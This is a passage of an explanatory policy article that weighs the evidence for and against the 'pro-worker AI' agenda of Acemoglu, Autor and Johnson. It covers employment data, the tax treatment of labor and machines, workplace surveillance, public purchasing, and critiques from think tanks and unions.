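But AI may not be the main cause. Before adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have college degrees halves the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that education could be either a rival explanation or the channel through which AI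 acts. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the declines before 2024 largely to causes other than AI.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of their earnings and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Their data end in 2024, so they cover only part of the period in which the American gap widened. The result is evidence against pessimistic forecasts, but it doesn't support the memo either, because it gives no sign that AI was raising anyone's pay.

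### Handing tasks over or sharing them

Payroll records give some support to the distinction between replacing and helping people. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its chatbot Claude in different occupations. The index separates automation, in which the user delegates a task, from augmentation, in which the user works through it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these patterns with employment and found that where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Where augmentation was one standard deviation more common, employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew by about 2.4 points more.

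For young workers, collaborative use has no clear relationship with employment. The data therefore suggest a modest benefit for experienced workers and no visible benefit for people trying to gain experience. The index covers only one company's products, and occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude may differ in other ways. Still, people use the same software for both collaboration and delegation, which fits the view that a tool can be pro-worker in some uses and not in others.

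### Is AI a better collaborator than replacement?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's optimism depends on the premise that AI will usually work better alongside people than in place of them. In 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues defended this premise mainly on grounds of reliability. Ordinary software follows fixed rules, so it can run unattended. AI learns from examples and improvises, which makes it useful for judgment but less trustworthy without supervision. They argue that a tool has to be nearly flawless to replace someone, because nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up numbers. A tool that assists someone, as a stethoscope assists a doctor, can be much less reliable and still help.

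They also doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, was close. The case for building tools around human expertise is weaker if AGI is near.

Automation doesn't have to be as reliable as the reliability argument implies. People make mistakes too, and an employer may accept a worse service if it is cheap enough. The customer-service menus criticized in the memo replaced people despite their many flaws.

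Collaboration is also harder than the stethoscope example suggests, because users have to recognize the AI's mistakes to keep them from doing harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. In their own study, the best customer-support agents followed the software's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work.

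AI has also been quickly catching up with skilled people. In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite 2025 research in which AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. They also report that AI's score on software engineering tests rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024.

These results leave a role for experts, because if a system falls short of a professional about half the time, someone has to recognize when it does. But a company can have the software attempt every task and pay people only to check the results and do the remaining work. This form of collaboration might need fewer people.

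Driverless taxis are a stronger counterexample, because driving has high stakes and requires constant judgment. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson note in their 2026 paper that services such as Waymo are spreading across American cities, and they expect these services to become safer and more convenient than taxis with drivers. Waymo has recalled its software more than once to fix faults, but its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

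Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will probably automate many core roles in driving, customer service, coding and other fields. In 2023 they had used customer service and coding as examples of how AI could supplement expertise. That premise may still be right for much of the economy, but it did not hold up well for their first examples.

### The skilled trades

The memo's claim that robots could not replace electricians and plumbers has held up better, though in 2026 Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson said more cautiously that such work was ill-suited to full automation "at least at present". Driverless cars are weak evidence against the claim, because driving means avoiding contact with objects, while an electrician has to reach into a wall and handle wiring that someone else installed decades ago.

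But pay in the trades could fall even without progress in robotics. An electrician earns her wage partly by knowing what is wrong and how to fix it safely, which is the knowledge Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want AI to provide. An app that lets an apprentice diagnose a rare fault might let a handyman do it too. As with the imaginary Aviation Maintenance Automator, employers might still need people for the manual work but no longer have to pay for expertise. Dexterity would then protect a tradesperson's wage only if it takes training to acquire.

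## What did the memo ask the federal government to do, and what came of it?

Before they could ask for new policies, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had to explain why companies would need federal help to build and buy tools that make workers more productive, since such tools should also benefit employers.

### Why the market might not do this alone

In the 2023 memo, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson put much of the blame for the push toward automation on managers. They argued that automation is easy to propose because it appears to save money, while investing in workers looks "messy, uncertain, and expensive", and that machines don't complain about pay or join unions. They also saw pressure from a tax code that favors equipment and an AI field that was mainly pursuing AGI. They added that a country has an interest in good jobs that an individual employer doesn't share.

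Gans objects to the 2026 paper on the grounds that a preference for machines is not in itself a market failure, a case where prices or incentives lead to a worse result for the economy as a whole. With fossil fuels the failure was clear, because nobody paid for the pollution. With AI, he can't see how the policies follow from any particular bias in the market, and he calls them a "laundry list".

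The paper's best answer concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose a woman earns $30 an hour at a very profitable company, and her best alternative is a job that pays $20 and produces about that much. A machine that does her work for $25 saves the company $5 an hour. But the economy spends $25 to free up labor worth $20, so it is $5 an hour worse off, and she loses $10 an hour. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn high rents.

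They also describe path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later ones more profitable. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation. Start-ups often build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell to them, so they pursue automation too. Some of the paper's other explanations are weaker. If good pro-worker tools are merely slow to appear, the authors expect the market to catch up. They also admit that workers may resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

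This answers about half of Gans's objection. The tax code and the dominance of a few companies are specific problems with matching remedies. The paper offers no such obvious remedy for rents, and the authors say that as economists they have little to offer on changing the AI field's ideology. They also don't know how large the problem is. No authoritative estimates exist, so they rely on "anecdotal evidence" that companies are concentrating on automation.

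### Equal taxes on people and machines

The memo's first request was to equalize the tax on employing workers and the tax on owning equipment or algorithms. The memo relied on estimates from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of that decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, the deductions firms take as their equipment loses value.

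The two rates apply to different things. The tax on labor applies to the whole wage, but the tax on capital applies only to what a machine earns beyond its own wear and tear. In an invented example, a worker needs to take home $49,000 a year. A machine that could replace her loses $40,000 of its value every year, and the investors who paid for it want $14,000 after tax. The employer's yearly cost then depends on the tax rates:

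| Tax rates | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $49,000 | $54,000 |
| 30% on labor, 5% on capital | $70,000 | $54,737 |
| 30% on both | $70,000 | $60,000 |
| 5% on both | $51,579 | $54,737 |

Without taxes the worker is cheaper, but at roughly the rates that followed the 2017 reforms, the machine is much cheaper. It remains cheaper if the tax on capital rises to 30 percent, because most of its cost is wear and tear, but the worker becomes cheaper if the tax on labor falls to 5 percent. The choice of which rate to change therefore matters a great deal, and the memo doesn't specify it. The example makes the simplifying assumption that the worker and the investors insist on the same income whatever the tax.

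In 2020, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates in their model are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital. Adopting these rates would raise employment by about 4 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points, though the gain in welfare is equivalent to only 0.38 percent of consumption. If such a reform is impossible, they favor an extra tax on automation itself, which the memo did not ask for. They reason that the last few tasks a firm automates are "so-so" automation, so leaving them to people reduces output only slightly and keeps more people employed.

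The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, objects in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that this reasoning ignores what workers do after their tasks are automated. A supermarket cashier replaced by self-checkout, it argues, can do other productive work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020), a technology policy think tank, disputed a related MIT report, arguing that the report compared taxes on labor and machinery wrongly and that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth.

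The 2020 paper cites some evidence that helps the critics. A study of US counties found that employment rose by 2 percent where firms benefited more from faster write-offs for equipment, although wages did not change. Tax breaks for machines can evidently create jobs, but Acemoglu and colleagues answer that lower taxes on labor, or cheaper capital combined with a tax on automation, would have created many more.

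Congress has since moved in the opposite direction. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they bought it, but that break was already shrinking when the memo came out. In July 2025, President Trump signed a tax law that permanently restored the full deduction and let firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States. An immediate deduction is worth more than one spread over several years, so both changes favor spending on equipment and software.

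### Surveillance and worker voice

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's second request was that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets federal workplace safety rules, limit the surveillance of workers. They also wanted to restrict poorly tested AI in hiring, firing and monitoring, and to give workers a say in how the technology develops. They did not describe how that would work.

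In 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues explained more fully how surveillance affects pay. An employer who can't watch everyone has a reason to pay well, because people who value their jobs work hard without supervision. Cheap monitoring weakens that reason. One of their examples is Teleperformance, a call-center company that has used AI to watch employees in their homes in Colombia. The software logs them as idle if they stop using the keyboard and mouse, and it sends managers screenshots of people eating at their desks.

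The federal government issued guidance on AI at work, but some of it was voluntary and some was later withdrawn. In October 2024 the Labor Department published voluntary best practices. In February 2025 the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organize, withdrew a 2022 memo that had warned employers about intrusive monitoring. Neither document was the kind of safety rule Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had requested. A year later they still wrote that health and safety rules "may need to be updated".

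States can act on their own, and California has done so with mixed results. Since 2022 it has barred warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom. But in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers.

Unions have won some limits on automated management and surveillance through their contracts. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of union members about these contract clauses. Bargaining for limits is closer to worker voice than an OSHA rule would be, but most American workers don't have a union.

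### Research, expertise and public purchasing

Third, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson asked for more research on AI that complements human workers. Competitions held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had helped start the development of self-driving cars, and they wanted similar contests for tools that pair AI with human expertise in schools, health care and the training of craft workers.

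By 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues had narrowed their research question to how to design AI so that people make better decisions with it and keep learning. They thought the government had enough money to make a difference, since it spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. They were less sure that it could find the talent, because industry hired almost 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A contest among publicly funded companies works only if the government lets most of them fail, as China does, and Acemoglu and colleagues doubted that this was politically possible in the United States. They were still making the case for such a program in February 2026, two and a half years after the memo.

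The memo's fourth request was for a "consultative AI division" that could advise any federal agency, from transport regulators to workplace inspectors. In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers, each serving a single agency, and the Trump administration kept these posts. The Commerce Department's standards agency set up an AI Safety Institute, which mainly tested powerful models and developed standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Neither the officers nor the institute are the shared, prestigious service that the memo described, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wrote in 2026 that the United States "currently" lacks the capacity they have in mind.

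The fifth request was for that service to also advise schools and public health programs on whether tools sold as human-complementary were good enough to adopt. The experts would have to be independent of the technology companies. In July 2025, the Department of Education issued guidance on how schools could spend federal grants on AI, including for tutoring, but the guidance included no product evaluations.

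Acemoglu and colleagues now put more weight on the government's power as a customer. Public insurance paid for 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion the country spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92 percent of spending on schools. They cite a precedent from 2009, when Congress began to reward hospitals for adopting electronic health records and to penalize those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Medicare and Medicaid could similarly set payment rates for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. The precedent shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but it doesn't show that public money can make the technology good for the people who have to use it.

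### From five requests to nine directions

The 2026 paper lists nine "policy directions", six of which continue the memo's five requests. The authors split research funding into grants and prize competitions, and they kept tax reform, worker voice, government expertise, and the focus on health care and education. They made these proposals more cautiously, writing that policy "could aim" for symmetric taxes where they had written "we should aim" in 2023. Surveillance, a main request in the memo, became an example under worker voice. Craft workers, one of the memo's three target groups for research, no longer have their own program.

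The three additions are antitrust enforcement, protection against "expertise theft" and looser occupational licensing. Stricter merger review is meant to leave room for companies whose business doesn't depend on automation. Expertise theft includes AI companies training on writers' and artists' work without paying, and employers recording their staff's work to train a replacement. Looser licensing would let nurse practitioners, paralegals and junior tradespeople use AI to do work that the rules reserve for others.

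The last two proposals have opposing effects. Protecting expertise keeps it scarce, while looser licensing lets more people compete with those who have it. Gans remarks that a doctor would not consider the licensing proposal pro-worker. One can defend both, since an employer who copies a worker's skill without paying differs from a nurse who learns to do part of a doctor's job. But that defense depends on fairness and access to good work, not on whether expertise gains market value.

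### Can governments steer AI toward workers?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thinks the whole project is misguided. Its *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that a technology's effects depend on millions of private decisions, and that officials lack the information to predict them. It adds that designing AI around today's jobs might prevent new kinds of work from appearing. One example it gives is how cash machines benefited bank tellers, but it leaves out the jobs tellers later lost to mobile banking. Including those losses would make the example stronger evidence that such effects are unpredictable, but weaker evidence that they turn out well.

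Acemoglu and colleagues partly accept the point about planning. They don't want the government to develop most of the AI for schools and hospitals or dictate how people use it, and they prefer competitions because officials might back the wrong idea. Their stronger argument is that the government already influences the outcome through taxes and purchases, since school systems have to choose some software and the tax code has to treat equipment in some way. AEI's objection applies much more strongly to a plan to pick winning products than to a change in tax rates.

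ITIF goes further and questions whether helping people do their current jobs is the right goal. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) cites studies in which kitchen workers, telemarketers, hotel desk clerks and others report low satisfaction with their work. ITIF wants machines to take over more of these jobs so that people can move to better ones. Americans who left farming did move to better jobs, but by the memo's account, people without degrees who later lost factory and office jobs often moved into worse work, including some of the jobs ITIF wants to automate. ITIF's argument holds only if better jobs exist and are open to the people displaced.

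Tadepalli divides most of the nine directions into two groups. Public purchasing, grants and prizes are meant to change the technology. He argues that these fail because nobody can certify a tool as pro-worker without knowing how the economy will respond. Taxes, antitrust, worker voice, intellectual property and licensing are meant to change incentives. He considers these coherent and thinks some will probably be necessary, but he calls them redistribution and objects to presenting them as a better kind of AI.

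His point about certification is right if a certificate is meant to guarantee higher wages. The memo's fifth request was only for a judgment on whether a tool was "of sufficient quality" for a school or clinic. A trial can show whether nurses diagnose more accurately with a tool, even if it can't show what nurses will earn in ten years. "Redistribution" is also too narrow a word for the second group. In the example above, a lower tax on labor changes whether the employer buys the machine. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their tax proposals aimed to raise employment, "not to redistribute income".

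### The phrase in politics

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the Trump administration would maintain a "pro-worker growth path for AI". This was the last of his four main points, according to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). In the second, he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Vance also said that AI would never replace human beings, a claim Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have never made.

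The law scholar Kevin Frazier, in *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda* (2025), identifies three policy areas in Vance's speech: immigration, workforce training and education. The education proposal was to teach students to use AI. None of the three matches a request in the memo. Frazier adds that the administration had not yet announced the investment in training that its goal would require. Vance used the phrase to promise that growth would benefit workers, whereas the memo used it to argue that growth alone might not.

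Unions and their allies have a different program. In 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, started a "Workers First Initiative on AI". The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches “Workers First Initiative on AI”* lists its principles, which begin with stronger labor rights and wider collective bargaining. They also include intellectual property, worker voice in research, and government purchasing, all of which appear in the 2026 paper.

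The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute then joined the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to labor, and two other groups in leading a joint letter that asked Congress to include worker protections in federal AI legislation, according to EPI's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The same four groups are publishing a "pro-worker AI policy playbook". Its first brief is about unemployment insurance, which would help if efforts to redirect AI fail. Susskind had accused Acemoglu of neglecting that possibility. The second brief, EPI's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, came out on November 30, 2026, and supports the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* similarly proposes industry-wide bargaining and boards that set standards for each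 industry.

### Is technology the real problem?

Despite the playbook's title, EPI's economists had earlier rejected much of the reasoning behind the memo. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame slow wage growth on weaker unions, a neglected minimum wage and policies that tolerated high unemployment. They note that wages grew well in the late 1990s, even as the internet spread, because unemployment was low. They also argue that if technology were displacing people on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing faster. Instead, the share of employment that shifted between occupations fell from about 13 percent in the 1940s to about 6 percent in the 2000s.

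Bivens and Zipperer use a truck's "black box" to show how power determines what a technology does. Trucking companies first installed the device to check that drivers were getting enough rest, and now use it to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving. The same data could prove that a driver spent hours waiting at a port and should get paid for it. Bivens and Zipperer think the strong truckers' union of the 1950s would have kept the box out of trucks. They conclude that Congress can do little for workers by regulating AI and should strengthen their bargaining position instead.

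This critique seriously challenges the memo's emphasis, but it doesn't show that technology is harmless. Much of it concerns an older theory, that computers raised demand for college graduates. Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on wages instead concerns people losing particular tasks to machines. Pay can also fall in an occupation without people leaving it. The slow change in occupations is still hard to reconcile with the claim that automation has been speeding up.

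The 2026 paper's argument about rents also complicates EPI's remedy. If firms aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, a union that wins higher pay gives its employer another reason to automate. Unions would therefore need a say over technology as well as wages. EPI reports that some unions have already negotiated protections against displacement by AI.
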